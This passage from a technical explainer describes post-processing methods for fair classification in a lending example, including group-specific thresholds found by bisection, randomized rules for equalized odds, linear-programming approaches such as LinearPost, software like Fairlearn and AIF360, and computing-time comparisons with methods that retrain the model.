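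For a fixed tolerance, bisection is much faster than increasing t in equal steps. Reaching t = 0.0576 from zero in increments of 0.0001 would take 576 steps, compared with 12 by bisection.

### When the disparity jumps

In a finite sample, the disparity falls in jumps as t grows, because each decision applies to a whole person. With 600 held-out applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 0, changing one decision moves the selection rate by 0.17 percentage points in group 1 or 0.25 in group 0. If no two people in a group share a score, the search therefore ends less than half a percentage point below the tolerance.

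Tied scores can cause much larger jumps. In the earlier lending example with four scores, where the lender wanted equal opportunity within 5 points, the disparity stays at 33 points until t reaches 0.1. Just above 0.1, everyone in group 1 who scored 0.6 loses approval and everyone in group 0 who scored 0.4 gains it. The true positive rates become 53% for group 1 and 80% for group 0, a disparity of −27 points. Bisection converges to 0.1 and returns a rule whose disparity is far outside the tolerance, now in group 0's favor.

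The program should therefore check the disparity of the final rule. If the disparity is below −δ, the lender can try one group's threshold from the lower end of the bracket with the other group's from the upper end. Here, both combinations work and give the same decisions as the two solutions we found earlier by hand.

If neither combination is within the tolerance, the lender can choose between the two ends at random for each applicant. Write D₋ for the disparity at the lower end and D₊ for the disparity at the upper end. Using the upper end's thresholds with probability

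q = (D₋ − δ)/(D₋ − D₊)

makes the expected disparity exactly δ. In the lending example, q is 47%. This adds about 57 expected errors, just as many as the earlier lottery among group 0 applicants who scored 0.4.

Fairlearn, a Python library for measuring and reducing unfairness, also chooses between thresholds at random. In an example from its user guide, *Threshold optimizer*, a model predicts whether hospital patients will be readmitted, with equal true positive rates for women and men. Women with scores above 0.110 get a positive prediction, and women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 get one with probability 0.371. The guide warns that random predictions are unacceptable in some settings.

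### Searching for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, D(t) is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, so the program counts only held-out applicants who repaid. It also uses the equal opportunity thresholds derived earlier, which depend on r₁ and r₀, the shares of all applicants who belong to each group and repay. The rest of the loop is the same.

The search can start from the bracket [0, r₁], because group 1's threshold, r₁/(2r₁ − t), reaches 1 at t = r₁. A wider bracket can fail, because the formula gives a negative threshold once t exceeds 2r₁. For example, if r₁ = 0.2 and the search starts from [0, 1], the first midpoint is t = 0.5, which gives group 1 a threshold of 0.2/(0.4 − 0.5) = −2. The program would then approve everyone in group 1 when it should approve nobody, find a large disparity, and raise t even further. For predictive equality, where D(t) counts only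 people who defaulted, the bracket should stop at d₀, the share of applicants who belong to group 0 and default.

In the worked example, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay, so r₁ = 0.36 and r₀ = 0.16. A threshold of 1/2 gives true positive rates of 78.1% in group 1 and 60.9% in group 0. For exact equality, the search ends at t ≈ 0.064, which gives thresholds of about 0.549 for group 1 and 0.417 for group 0, and a true positive rate of 72.8% in both. Accuracy falls by 0.52 points, less than half the drop under demographic parity. The selection rates still differ by almost 9 points.

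Counting only repayers also leaves less data. Of 1,000 held-out applicants, about 160 would be repayers in group 0. Changing the decision for one of them moves the group's true positive rate by 0.6 percentage points but its selection rate by only 0.25. The lender also has to know who repaid, and it usually knows this only for people it approved in the past.

The 2024 paper instead estimates the true positive rate from all held-out applicants, weighting each by their score. This makes the estimate less noisy, but any error in the scores carries over into the measured disparity. A lender with enough known outcomes can avoid that problem by counting the applicants who actually repaid.

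### The cost of the search

To compute the disparity for one value of t, the program compares each of the n held-out scores with a threshold, which takes time proportional to n. The disparity changes only where someone's decision changes, which happens at no more than n values of t. If the program lists these values in order, bisection finds the right one after about log₂ n evaluations of the disparity. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore give the total running time as O(n log n), meaning that it grows no faster than n log n.

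For a million held-out applicants, the search takes about 20 evaluations and 20 million comparisons. If the program stops at a fixed precision, as in the pseudocode, the number of steps does not depend on n.

A lender who wants to try many tolerances can avoid most of this work by sorting the applicants once by the shift t at which their decisions change. Under demographic parity, an applicant in group 1 with a score s above 1/2 loses approval at t = p₁(2s − 1), and an applicant in group 0 with a score below 1/2 gains approval at t = p₀(1 − 2s). In the worked example, a score of 0.58 in group 1 and a score of 0.38 in group 0 both give t = 0.096, the shift for full parity.

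The program sorts applicants by these values of t and goes through the list once. It starts from D(0) and subtracts 1/n₁ for each change in group 1 and 1/n₀ for each change in group 0, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of held-out applicants in each group. The running total gives the disparity at every possible t. Sorting takes O(n log n) time. Each new tolerance then needs only one search through the stored totals, about 20 lookups for a million applicants, which is far faster than retraining.

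*Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (Jang, Shi and Wang, 2021) introduces GSTAR, which fits a smooth curve to the scores for each combination of group and outcome, then calculates error rates from the curves instead of counting errors repeatedly. It adjusts both thresholds with the Gauss–Newton method, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a simpler linear one. With T adjustments, the running time is O(n + T), because the program reads the data only once.

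GSTAR can also combine several fairness measures in one objective. But the user sets a weight λ on fairness instead of a tolerance, and has to try different weights to reach a particular disparity. Its thresholds depend on how well the curves fit the scores. For a single measure with a fixed tolerance, bisection is simpler, and its extra factor of log n hardly matters.

### Software

Three Python packages offer related methods, but none of them searches over t.

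Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer class is based on the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues. For demographic parity, it searches over the selection rate itself, using a default grid of 1,000 values between 0 and 1. At each value, it computes the highest accuracy possible in each group and averages these accuracies, weighted by group size. In the worked example, the best common rate is 52.5%, so this search finds the same thresholds as the search over t.

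ThresholdOptimizer originally required the groups' rates to be exactly equal. Since version 0.13.0, which piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates to October 2025, the `tol` parameter has let them differ by a chosen amount, but `tol` does not work for equalized odds.

Two other settings are easy to get wrong. By default, the class trains the model itself and sets the thresholds on the same data. To set them on held-out data, the lender has to pass a trained model with `prefit=True`. The other setting, `predict_method`, controls whether the class uses the model's scores or its yes-or-no predictions. Before version 0.10, it used the predictions by default. Because these have only two values, each group has only three possible thresholds, which approve everyone, approve nobody or keep the model's decisions.

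AIF360, another fairness library, offers reject option classification, which uses one central threshold with a margin on either side. Within the margin, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets a yes and everyone in the advantaged group gets a no. That amounts to two group-specific thresholds, one at each edge of the margin. By default, the program tries 100 central thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, with 50 margins each, to find a combination that keeps the difference in selection rates between −0.05 and 0.05.

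Because the central threshold can move, this search can come close to any pair of thresholds in which the advantaged group has the higher one. The best pair for parity in the worked example, 0.58 and 0.38, has a center of 0.48 and a margin of 0.10, but the program may have to try 5,000 combinations to find it. AIF360 also has a simpler version with a fixed center of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 by default. Its thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 happen to give parity in this example, but they lower accuracy by 1.25 points, slightly more than the best pair does. On other data the default margin could leave a large disparity, so the user would have to tune it.

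error-parity was built for approximate fairness and accepts a tolerance for every measure it supports, including equalized odds. For each group, it computes the true and false positive rates at every threshold, which together form the group's ROC curve. A small optimization then picks one point for each group so that the total cost of errors is as low as possible within the tolerance. If the chosen point lies between two thresholds, the program mixes them at random. By default, error-parity's *Source code for error_parity.threshold_optimizer* keeps at most 1,000 points per curve. It needs known outcomes even for demographic parity, because it always starts from ROC curves.

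The lender can also pass precomputed scores to error-parity. In a code review on GitHub, a developer explained that scoring is the slowest part of the fit, so anyone trying a hundred tolerances should score the data once and reuse the results.

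## Equalized odds, several groups and several constraints

The search over the shift parameter t handles two groups and one fairness measure. Lenders often need to handle more, because race usually has more than two categories and equalized odds compares two rates at once. Some of these cases still require a search over only one number, while others require a search over two or more. Sometimes the best rule doesn't use thresholds alone.

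### Demographic parity with many groups

Zeng and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the most accurate rule with exactly equal selection rates has one threshold per group. The threshold for group a is 1/2 + t_a/(2p_a), where the shifts t_a add up to zero across groups.

With ten groups this looks like a search over nine numbers. But if we multiply each threshold by its group's share of the population and add the results, the shifts cancel:

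Σ p_a · (1/2 + t_a/(2p_a)) = 1/2 + (1/2) · Σ t_a = 1/2.

The average threshold, weighted by group size, is therefore 1/2. This lets the lender search over the common selection rate instead of the shifts:

1. Guess a selection rate.
2. In each group, set the threshold so that exactly this share of the group scores above it.
3. Average the thresholds, weighted by group size. If the average is above 1/2, raise the rate, and if it is below 1/2, lower the rate.

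A higher rate lowers every threshold, so the average falls as the rate rises and bisection finds the answer.

To see why the average threshold should be 1/2, suppose the lender raises the common rate slightly, so that it approves an extra 0.1% of every group. The new people in group a have scores at that group's threshold θ_a, and approving each of them gains 2θ_a − 1. The total gain is proportional to Σ p_a(2θ_a − 1). When the average threshold is above 1/2, this sum is positive and the lender should approve more people. At exactly 1/2, no change in the common rate helps. If the two kinds of error are weighted differently, the average should be c instead.

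Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the applicants, and their repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0 to 0.8, respectively. A threshold of 1/2 for everyone gives selection rates of 62.5%, 50% and 37.5%. Selecting every group at the same rate r requires thresholds of 1 − 0.8r, 0.9 − 0.8r and 0.8 − 0.8r, whose weighted average is 0.93 − 0.8r. This average equals 1/2 at r = 53.75%, which gives thresholds of 0.57, 0.47 and 0.37. Accuracy falls from 70.9% to 70.1%.

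Extra groups add little to the computing time. Once the program has sorted each group's scores, every guess needs only one lookup per group.

The same approach works for equal opportunity, which requires a common true positive rate. To approve one more repayer in a group with threshold θ, the lender must approve about 1/θ more applicants. So the thresholds are right when the average of 1/θ, weighted by each group's number of would-be repayers, equals 2. For predictive equality, the average of 1/(1 − θ), weighted by each group's number of would-be defaulters, must equal 2.

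If the lender accepts a tolerance of δ, the highest and lowest selection rates may differ by up to δ, which is the same as keeping every group's rate within δ/2 of some central rate. For a given central rate, the lender leaves a group's rate alone if it is already inside this band and otherwise moves it to the nearest edge. The lender then only has to find the best central rate. In the three-group example with δ = 0.10, the best thresholds are 0.534, 0.5 and 0.414, and the selection rates are 58.2%, 50% and 48.2%. The middle group keeps its original threshold, and accuracy falls by 0.26 points instead of 0.76.

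### Several protected attributes

Lenders may also have to consider several attributes together. Zeng and colleagues note that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recognises 11 types of discrimination. Lenders can treat each combination of attributes as a group. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, and the search above applies unchanged.

Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that when groups are defined by combinations of attributes, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Eleven yes-or-no attributes would make 2,048 groups. With 10,000 held-out applicants, the average group would have fewer than five people, too few to set a threshold.

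Alternatively, the lender can require parity between the sexes and between the races, but not among the combinations of sex and race. Each requirement then adds its own shift to the threshold, so a Black woman's threshold combines the shift for women with the shift for Black applicants. This takes fewer parameters, but it can leave large gaps between combinations. Suppose the four groups are equal in size and the lender approves 70% of White men, 30% of Black men, 30% of White women and 70% of Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and White applicants, but within each sex the rates for Black and White applicants differ by 40 percentage points.

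The rules for several attributes in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* cover limits on the ratio of two rates as well as on their difference.

### Equalized odds and the ROC curve

We can see which rules can equalise both error rates by plotting each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it approves everybody. A more informative score gives a curve closer to the top left corner, where the lender approves every repayer and no defaulter.

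Exact equalized odds means that both groups are at the same point on this plot. If their curves cross, one ordinary threshold per group can achieve it. In the earlier two-group example, where group 1's probabilities run evenly from 0.2 to 1 and group 0's from 0 to 0.8, the curves cross at thresholds of 0.567 for group 1 and 0.433 for group 0. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 70.7% and a false positive rate of 29.3%. Accuracy falls by 0.56 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.52 points for equal opportunity alone.

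In the lending example with four scores, each curve has only a few points:

| Scores approved | Group 1, false positive rate | Group 1, true positive rate | Group 0, false positive rate | Group 0, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 53% | 3% | 20% |
| 0.6 and above | 50% | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.4 and above | 80% | 97% | 47% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two groups' curves meet only where the lender approves everybody or nobody. But the lender can mix two thresholds at random. If it applies one threshold to a random half of a group and another to the rest, the group's rates are halfway between the points for those two thresholds. By mixing thresholds in any proportions, the lender can reach every point in the curve's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve.

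Exact equalized odds is possible at any point that lies in every group's hull. Here the lender can approve group 0 applicants who score at least 0.4 and group 1 applicants who score at least 0.6, but reject a randomly chosen ninth of the group 1 applicants who score exactly 0.6. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 47% and a true positive rate of 80%. Accuracy is 66.7%, compared with 70% for a single threshold of 1/2.

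### When the lottery reaches beyond ties

The lottery in that example affects only people with the same score. A more troubling lottery is needed when the model predicts much better for one group than for the other.

Suppose two equally large groups have calibrated scores. Half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half 0.1, while half of group 0 scores 0.7 and half 0.3. With a threshold of 1/2, the true and false positive rates are 90% and 10% in group 1, and 70% and 30% in group 0. Group 1's ROC curve lies above group 0's everywhere except at the ends. No rule based on these scores can give group 0 rates of 90% and 10%, so the lender can equalize the rates only by making less accurate decisions about group 1.

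The best way to do so is to refuse a random quarter of the group 1 applicants who score 0.9 and approve a random quarter of those who score 0.1. Group 1's rates become 70% and 30%, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, while the decisions for group 0 stay the same.

Such a rule is open to several objections. Some applicants with a 90% chance of repaying are refused while others with a 10% chance get loans. Two people with identical applications can receive different decisions, which Xian and Zhao note may seem unfair to them as individuals. The lender also has to store the result of each draw, because otherwise a refused applicant could apply again and hope for a better one. Finally, the rule makes the groups equal only by making one of them worse off.

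### Equalized odds within a tolerance

Accepting a small disparity reduces the need for random decisions. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) needed approximate equalized odds for a large comparison of fairness methods, and they wrote the problem as a linear program. A linear program is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it efficiently.

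Let F_a and T_a be the false and true positive rates of group a, and let d_a and r_a be the shares of the whole population who belong to group a and would default or repay. If both kinds of error count equally, the program is

minimise Σ [d_a · F_a + r_a · (1 − T_a)],

subject to:

- (F_a, T_a) lies in the hull of group a, for every group;
- |F_a − F_b| ≤ δ and |T_a − T_b| ≤ δ, for every pair of groups.

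Each group now has its own point. Adding groups adds variables and constraints but doesn't change the method. The error-parity package, described earlier, uses this optimization to choose its thresholds.

In an example from Cruz and Hardt's paper, exact equality requires random decisions for some groups, but a tolerance of 5 points removes that need by letting every group move to the edge of its hull. The effect of a tolerance depends on the data. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a tolerance of 5 points raises group 1's accuracy only from 70% to 75%, and the best rule remains partly random until the tolerance reaches 20 points.

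### Thresholds with two parameters

Zeng and colleagues give a threshold formula for equalized odds. It follows from the same shopping argument as before, with a price t₁ on the gap in true positive rates and a price t₂ on the gap in false positive rates. The lender approves someone in group 1 when

2η − 1 > t₁ · η/r₁ + t₂ · (1 − η)/d₁.

Collecting the terms in η gives the threshold for group 1, and changing the signs of both prices gives the one for group 0:

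group 1: (1 + t₂/d₁) / (2 − t₁/r₁ + t₂/d₁)

group 0: (1 − t₂/d₀) / (2 + t₁/r₀ − t₂/d₀)

Setting t₂ to zero gives the thresholds for equal opportunity, and setting t₁ to zero gives those for predictive equality.

In the example with evenly spread probabilities, exact equalized odds requires t₁ ≈ −0.064 and t₂ ≈ 0.130. Group 1 starts with the higher true positive rate, but equalising the false positive rates alone pushes group 0's true positive rate slightly above group 1's, so t₁ must be negative to correct this.

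The lender can often avoid a search over two numbers. It can first find the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity alone, then check whether the false positive rates are also within the tolerance. If they are, the lender can stop, because a rule that is the most accurate under one constraint and also satisfies the other is the most accurate under both. If not, the lender can try predictive equality alone and check the true positive rates.

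With a tolerance of 5 points in the same example, the search for equal opportunity leaves a gap of 5.8 points in false positive rates, which exceeds the tolerance. The search for predictive equality ends at thresholds of 0.543 and 0.448, where the gap in true positive rates is 4.7 points, so equalized odds holds within the tolerance. Accuracy falls by 0.28 points.

If both attempts fail, the lender has to adjust t₁ and t₂ together. It can run one bisection inside another, finding the best t₁ for each trial value of t₂. A single search takes 12 evaluations of the disparity, so the nested search takes about 144.

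Zeng and colleagues overstate their result when they say that suitable values of t₁ and t₂ exist for every positive tolerance, provided that scores vary smoothly. Suppose we spread out the scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 slightly, so that no two people tie. At a tolerance of 5 points, the best rule still makes random decisions in group 1, because its rates of 75% and 25% lie well below the curve and no threshold produces them. This rule requires t₁ = r₁ and t₂ = −d₁. The right-hand side of the approval condition is then 2η − 1 for everyone in group 1, which exactly cancels the gain, and the formula for the threshold becomes 0/0. The theorem leaves this case out because it allows only values strictly inside these limits.

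A lender who uses the formula should therefore compare its result with that of the linear program. If the program does much better, the formula has missed a rule with random decisions, and the lender has to decide whether such a rule is acceptable.

### LinearPost and the cost of more constraints

Xian and Zhao extend the linear-programming approach to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as sorting people into five income brackets. Their algorithm, LinearPost, covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and also works when the decision rule does not take group membership as an input.

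An ordinary classifier picks the outcome with the lowest estimated risk of error. LinearPost adds an adjustment to each risk before choosing. The adjustment depends on the outcome and on the person's probability of belonging to each group, and it makes an outcome more likely for groups that would otherwise receive it too rarely. Solving the linear program gives the weights in the adjustment. When there are two outcomes and the lender knows everyone's group, LinearPost again uses one threshold per group for demographic parity.

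LinearPost also adds a tiny random number to each risk to break ties. Under equalized odds, the algorithm in effect divides this noise by the denominator of the threshold formula. When the denominator is close to zero, as in the case the theorem leaves out, even tiny noise can outweigh the score, and the decisions become random. Xian and Zhao suggest removing the noise and adjusting the tolerance instead to avoid this.

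The linear program grows with the number of people, outcomes and groups. It has one variable for each pair of person and outcome. On Adult, with two outcomes, Xian and Zhao used about 17,000 people to set the weights, giving about 34,000 variables. On ACSIncome, a larger and newer set of US census data, they used about 117,000 people with five racial groups and five income brackets, giving about 580,000 variables. Equalized odds adds 16 fairness constraints on Adult and 250 on ACSIncome.

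The solver took less than a second on Adult and up to about 88 seconds on ACSIncome with five groups and five outcomes.

Trying combinations of weights would scale far worse. With 100 candidate values for each weight, two weights make 10,000 combinations and five make 10 billion. Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with a method that searches a grid of such combinations on labelled data. The grid method's running time grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so they limited the grid to 5,000 points.

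### Why predictive parity can break the threshold form

LinearPost cannot enforce predictive parity, which requires the share of approved applicants who would repay to be equal across groups. The other measures compare approval rates in fixed sets of people, such as everyone in a group or all its repayers. For predictive parity, the denominator is the number of people approved, which depends on the decision rule, so the disparity is not linear in the rule.

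Thresholds may then be unable to satisfy the constraint. Lowering a group's threshold brings in riskier applicants and reduces the share of approved applicants who would repay. But this share cannot fall below the group's base rate, which it reaches when the lender approves everyone.

Suppose that half of group 1 scores 0.9 and half scores 0.6, so its base rate is 75%. Half of group 0 scores 0.7 and half scores 0.3. In group 0, the share of approved applicants who repay is highest, at 70%, if the lender approves only those who score 0.7. In group 1, that share is 75% even if the lender approves everyone, so no threshold can bring it down to 70%.

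To reach 70%, the lender has to refuse some of the safest people in group 1. If it approves everyone who scores 0.6 but only half of those who score 0.9, the share of approved applicants who repay is (0.6 + 0.45)/1.5 = 70%. Accuracy in group 1 falls from 75% to 55%. The rule satisfies predictive parity between the groups by giving safer applicants in group 1 a lower chance of a loan than riskier ones.

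In *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (2022), Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng prove that group-specific thresholds remain optimal when the groups differ only moderately. They also show that when the differences are large, thresholds can stop being optimal, and the optimal rule can be unfair within a group.

### Meeting several measures at once

Jiang and Dobriban designed a method for combining predictive parity with the other measures. Like Cruz and Hardt, they choose target error rates inside each group's hull before constructing a rule. The selection rate is a linear function of the error rates, so demographic parity can be added directly to the linear program as a constraint.

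For predictive parity, they fix a central value q and require every group's share of repayers among approved applicants to be within δ/2 of q. With q fixed, the constraint becomes linear. If π is a group's base rate, the upper limit is

π · T ≤ (q + δ/2) · [π · T + (1 − π) · F].

The lower limit has the same form. The program solves the problem for 1,000 values of q and keeps the best solution.

The program then builds a rule that produces the target rates. If a target lies on the edge of a group's hull, one threshold or a mixture of two is enough. If it lies inside, the program replaces some threshold decisions with random ones. In the earlier group with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, it could move the rates from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30% by deciding half the cases with a fair coin, which would reverse a quarter of all decisions. The program searches for the starting thresholds that require the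 fewest expected reversals.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on COMPAS with two racial groups and on ACSIncome with five. They set a tolerance of 5 points for demographic parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and predictive parity at the same time, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. For comparison, they ran LinearPost with demographic parity alone.

| | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in predictive parity |
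|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no constraint | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity only | 67% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| COMPAS, all four measures | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| ACSIncome, no constraint | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity only | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 |
| ACSIncome, all four measures | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Enforcing demographic parity alone lowered accuracy by only one point on each dataset, and on COMPAS it also brought the gaps in both error rates below 5 points. But it made predictive parity worse on both datasets. Meeting all four measures lowered accuracy by a further 6 points on COMPAS and 9 on ACSIncome.

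Most of this loss seems unavoidable with these scores. Even when Jiang and Dobriban calculated the best possible rates from the test data, which no real user could do, accuracy was only 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome. Randomization reversed about 6% of the threshold decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. The average gap in predictive parity was still 7 points, above the tolerance of 5. Jiang and Dobriban count this as meeting the limit because it is within two standard deviations.

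The fairness measures are easier to meet with fewer, larger groups. When the groups in ACSIncome were men and women instead of five racial groups, meeting all four measures lowered accuracy from 79% to 75%.

The method can also limit a gap that the table leaves out, the difference between groups in the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. On ACSIncome with five groups, this gap rose from 8 to 23 points when the program enforced the other four measures. In a second experiment, Jiang and Dobriban limited this gap together with equal opportunity and predictive parity, and dropped the other two measures. A tolerance of 5 points was often impossible to meet, so they allowed 10. Even then, the program had to loosen the tolerance in 66% of the runs with five groups, by about 4% on average.

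Accuracy in that experiment fell from 78% to 57%. The gap in selection rates doubled from 24 to 48 points, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 9 to 57 points. With only two groups, men and women, the same three constraints had almost no effect on accuracy.

The computing time also grows, because two measures of this kind require a grid of 100 by 100 central values, or 10,000 linear programs. The search has to repeat the whole grid each time it loosens the tolerance. The longest run, on ACSIncome with five groups, took about an hour.

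## Computing time compared with methods that retrain the model

A lender that uses group-specific thresholds trains its model once. If it later tightens the tolerance or switches from demographic parity to equal opportunity, it only has to search again over its existing scores. Most other fairness methods build the requirement into the data or the training, so each change means training a new model. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 341 fairness methods, of which more than 200 change the training procedure and only 56 adjust the outputs of a trained model.

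How much slower the retraining methods are depends on how often they refit the model and how many settings the lender wants to try.

### Resampling and reweighting

The 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues offers the clearest comparison because it presents one method for each stage. All three are designed to reach the same optimal rule and search for the same shift parameter t. They differ in what the lender has to redo each time t changes.

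The pre-processing method, Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, changes how many repayers and defaulters from each group appear in the training data. An ordinary model trained on the resampled data makes the same decisions with the usual threshold of 1/2 as a model trained on the original data makes with group-specific thresholds.

Let θ be the threshold that a group should face. The lender gives repayers in that group a weight of 1 − θ and defaulters a weight of θ, and resamples the group in those proportions. Among people whose true probability of repayment is η, repayers are now in the majority exactly when

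(1 − θ) · η > θ · (1 − η),

which simplifies to η > θ.

In the earlier example with evenly spread probabilities, full demographic parity required thresholds of 0.58 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 0. In group 1, the weights are 0.42 for repayers and 0.58 for defaulters, so the lender can keep all the defaulters and a random 72% of the repayers. In group 0, the weights are 0.62 for repayers and 0.38 for defaulters, so the lender can keep all the defaulters and duplicate enough repayers to increase their number by 63%.

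The lender does not know the right t in advance, so it has to test several values. Thresholding tests each value with one pass over stored scores, whereas resampling produces a new dataset for each value, and the lender has to train a model on it before measuring the disparity. A 15-step bisection with resampling therefore takes 15 trainings, in addition to the first one at t = 0.

Refitting also makes the search noisier. For a fixed model, the disparity never rises as t grows, but it sometimes does when each step draws a new random sample and refits the model. Bisection may then discard the wrong half of the bracket. To limit this, Zeng and colleagues keep the previous sample and add or remove only as many people as the new proportions require. In their simulations, this was more stable than drawing a fresh sample each time.

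Their in-processing method, Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification, puts the same weights into the training loss instead of copying or dropping people's records. It weights a false positive by θ and a false negative by 1 − θ, and we saw earlier that a lender who weights the errors this way should use a threshold of θ. Weighting the loss avoids the randomness of resampling, but changing t still changes the weights, so the model has to be trained again.

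The printed pseudocode for both methods has the same two misprints as the thresholding loop. They matter more here, because each step in the wrong direction wastes a full training run.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refitting at every step can be slow for large datasets and complex models. For models that learn gradually, such as neural networks, they suggest that the lender change t during training. In their experiments, they trained the network normally for the first quarter of the run, then updated t 15 times at equal intervals, each time continuing from the current network with the new weights or the new sample. On Adult, where a run passes through the data 200 times, this meant 50 ordinary passes and then an update every 10 passes. The whole search takes one training run, but the lender has to repeat it for each new tolerance.

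### Exponentiated gradient

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2018, which they called a reductions approach because it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training problems. Its main version, exponentiated gradient, sets a penalty for disparity, similar to the price t in the shopping argument, and trains a model on data weighted to reflect that penalty.

For demographic parity, we can work out the training weights from the loss for each decision. Suppose the penalty is 0.096 and group 1 makes up 60% of applicants. Approving anyone in group 1 then adds 0.096/0.6 = 0.16 to the loss, and any error adds 1. Approving a defaulter is an error, so its loss is 1.16 higher than that of refusal. Refusing a repayer is an error, so the loss for approval is 0.84 lower. Defaulters in group 1 therefore get a weight of 1.16 in training and repayers get 0.84, the same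 proportions as the 0.58 and 0.42 in the resampling example.

The program then measures the new model's disparity. It raises the penalty for disparity if the model exceeds the allowed limit and lowers it if the model is below the limit, using an exponential factor that gives the method its name. Then it trains another model, and it repeats these steps for many rounds. The final rule is a random mixture of the models from different rounds, so the lender has to store them and accept some random decisions.

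This approach works with any training method that accepts weights, and the user can set the permitted disparity directly. But each setting can require training the model dozens of times. A simpler version, called grid search, trains one model for each disparity penalty on a fixed list and keeps the best.

### Penalties and adversarial training

Other in-processing methods add a penalty for disparity to the training loss. The user chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and the program trains one model for that λ.

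The disparity itself is hard to use as a penalty when training a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions, so the measured disparity stays the same and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Cho and colleagues solved this in 2020 with kernel density estimation, which replaces each score with a small smooth curve centred on it. The share of a group above the threshold then becomes an area under these curves, which changes slightly with every change in the parameters.

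Adversarial training, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses two models. The first predicts repayment, and the second, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the first model's output. The two are trained together, and the first is also trained to make the adversary's predictions worse. If a good adversary cannot predict the group, the outputs carry little information about it. A parameter α sets how strongly the adversary affects the first model. Training can be unstable because each model has to adjust as the other improves.

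Neither λ nor α directly sets a limit on disparity, so a lender who wants a disparity of at most 5 points has to train a model, measure its disparity, adjust the parameter and train again.

### How the trainings add up

We can put all these costs into one comparison. Let C be the time needed to train an ordinary model once, and let r be the time for one run of the fairness method, as a multiple of C. Suppose the lender wants m settings, and each takes k runs to reach the desired disparity. Retraining then takes

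m · k · r · C.

If one threshold search takes time u, thresholding takes

C + m · u.

Since u is usually tiny compared with C, thresholding is faster by a factor of about m · k · r. Suppose ordinary training takes an hour, the lender wants ten tolerances, and resampling needs 12 one-hour trainings to find t for each tolerance. Resampling then takes 120 hours, while thresholding takes an hour and a few seconds.

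Changing the fairness measure also creates a new setting, so a lender comparing demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality at ten tolerances each has 30 settings.

The table applies this count to the three methods of Zeng and colleagues, with 15 steps of bisection for each tolerance:

| Method | Trainings for one tolerance | Trainings for ten tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling or cost-sensitive training, full refit at each step | 16 | 151 |
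| The same, with t updated during training | 1 | 10 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 1 | 1 |

The total of 151 trainings counts the one at t = 0 only once, since all the searches share it. A lender could reduce the total further by storing every model and starting each new search from the narrowest bracket already known. With the shortcut, the first quarter of all ten runs is the same ordinary training, so doing that part once would reduce the total from 10 trainings to 7.75, and thresholding would still be nearly eight times as fast.

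### Measured times on Adult

Zeng and colleagues timed their thresholding method, FairBayes, in their 2022 manuscript. They used a small neural network trained on the Adult dataset and ran the experiment on a personal computer with an Intel Core i9-9920X processor and an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. For each method, they drew a curve showing the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity.

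| Method | Settings | Total time | Time per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBayes | 50 | 67 s | 1.3 s |
| Kernel density penalty | 10 | 1,415 s | 142 s |
| Adversarial training | 10 | 2,279 s | 228 s |

They conclude that their method, FairBayes, is two orders of magnitude faster. That is true per setting, where it is 106 times as fast as the kernel density method and 170 times as fast as adversarial training. In total time, it is only 21 and 34 times as fast, respectively.

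These two sets of numbers differ because of the number of settings. FairBayes trains one model however many tolerances the user asks for, so it would have taken almost as long for ten tolerances as for 50. For a lender who wants ten points on the curve, the kernel density method takes 21 times as long as FairBayes, and the adversarial method takes 34 times as long. For 50 points, they would have taken about two hours and a little over three hours, which is 106 and 170 times as long as FairBayes. For a single point, the kernel density method takes about twice as long as FairBayes, and the adversarial method takes about three times as long.

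### Measured times on images and tables

Sakata and Fukuchi give more detailed timings, measured on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, and separate training time from the time taken to change the setting afterwards. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used two collections of face photographs. In CelebA, which has about 200,000 images, the model predicts whether people labelled a face attractive. In UTKFace, which has over 20,000, it predicts whether someone is at least 30 years old.

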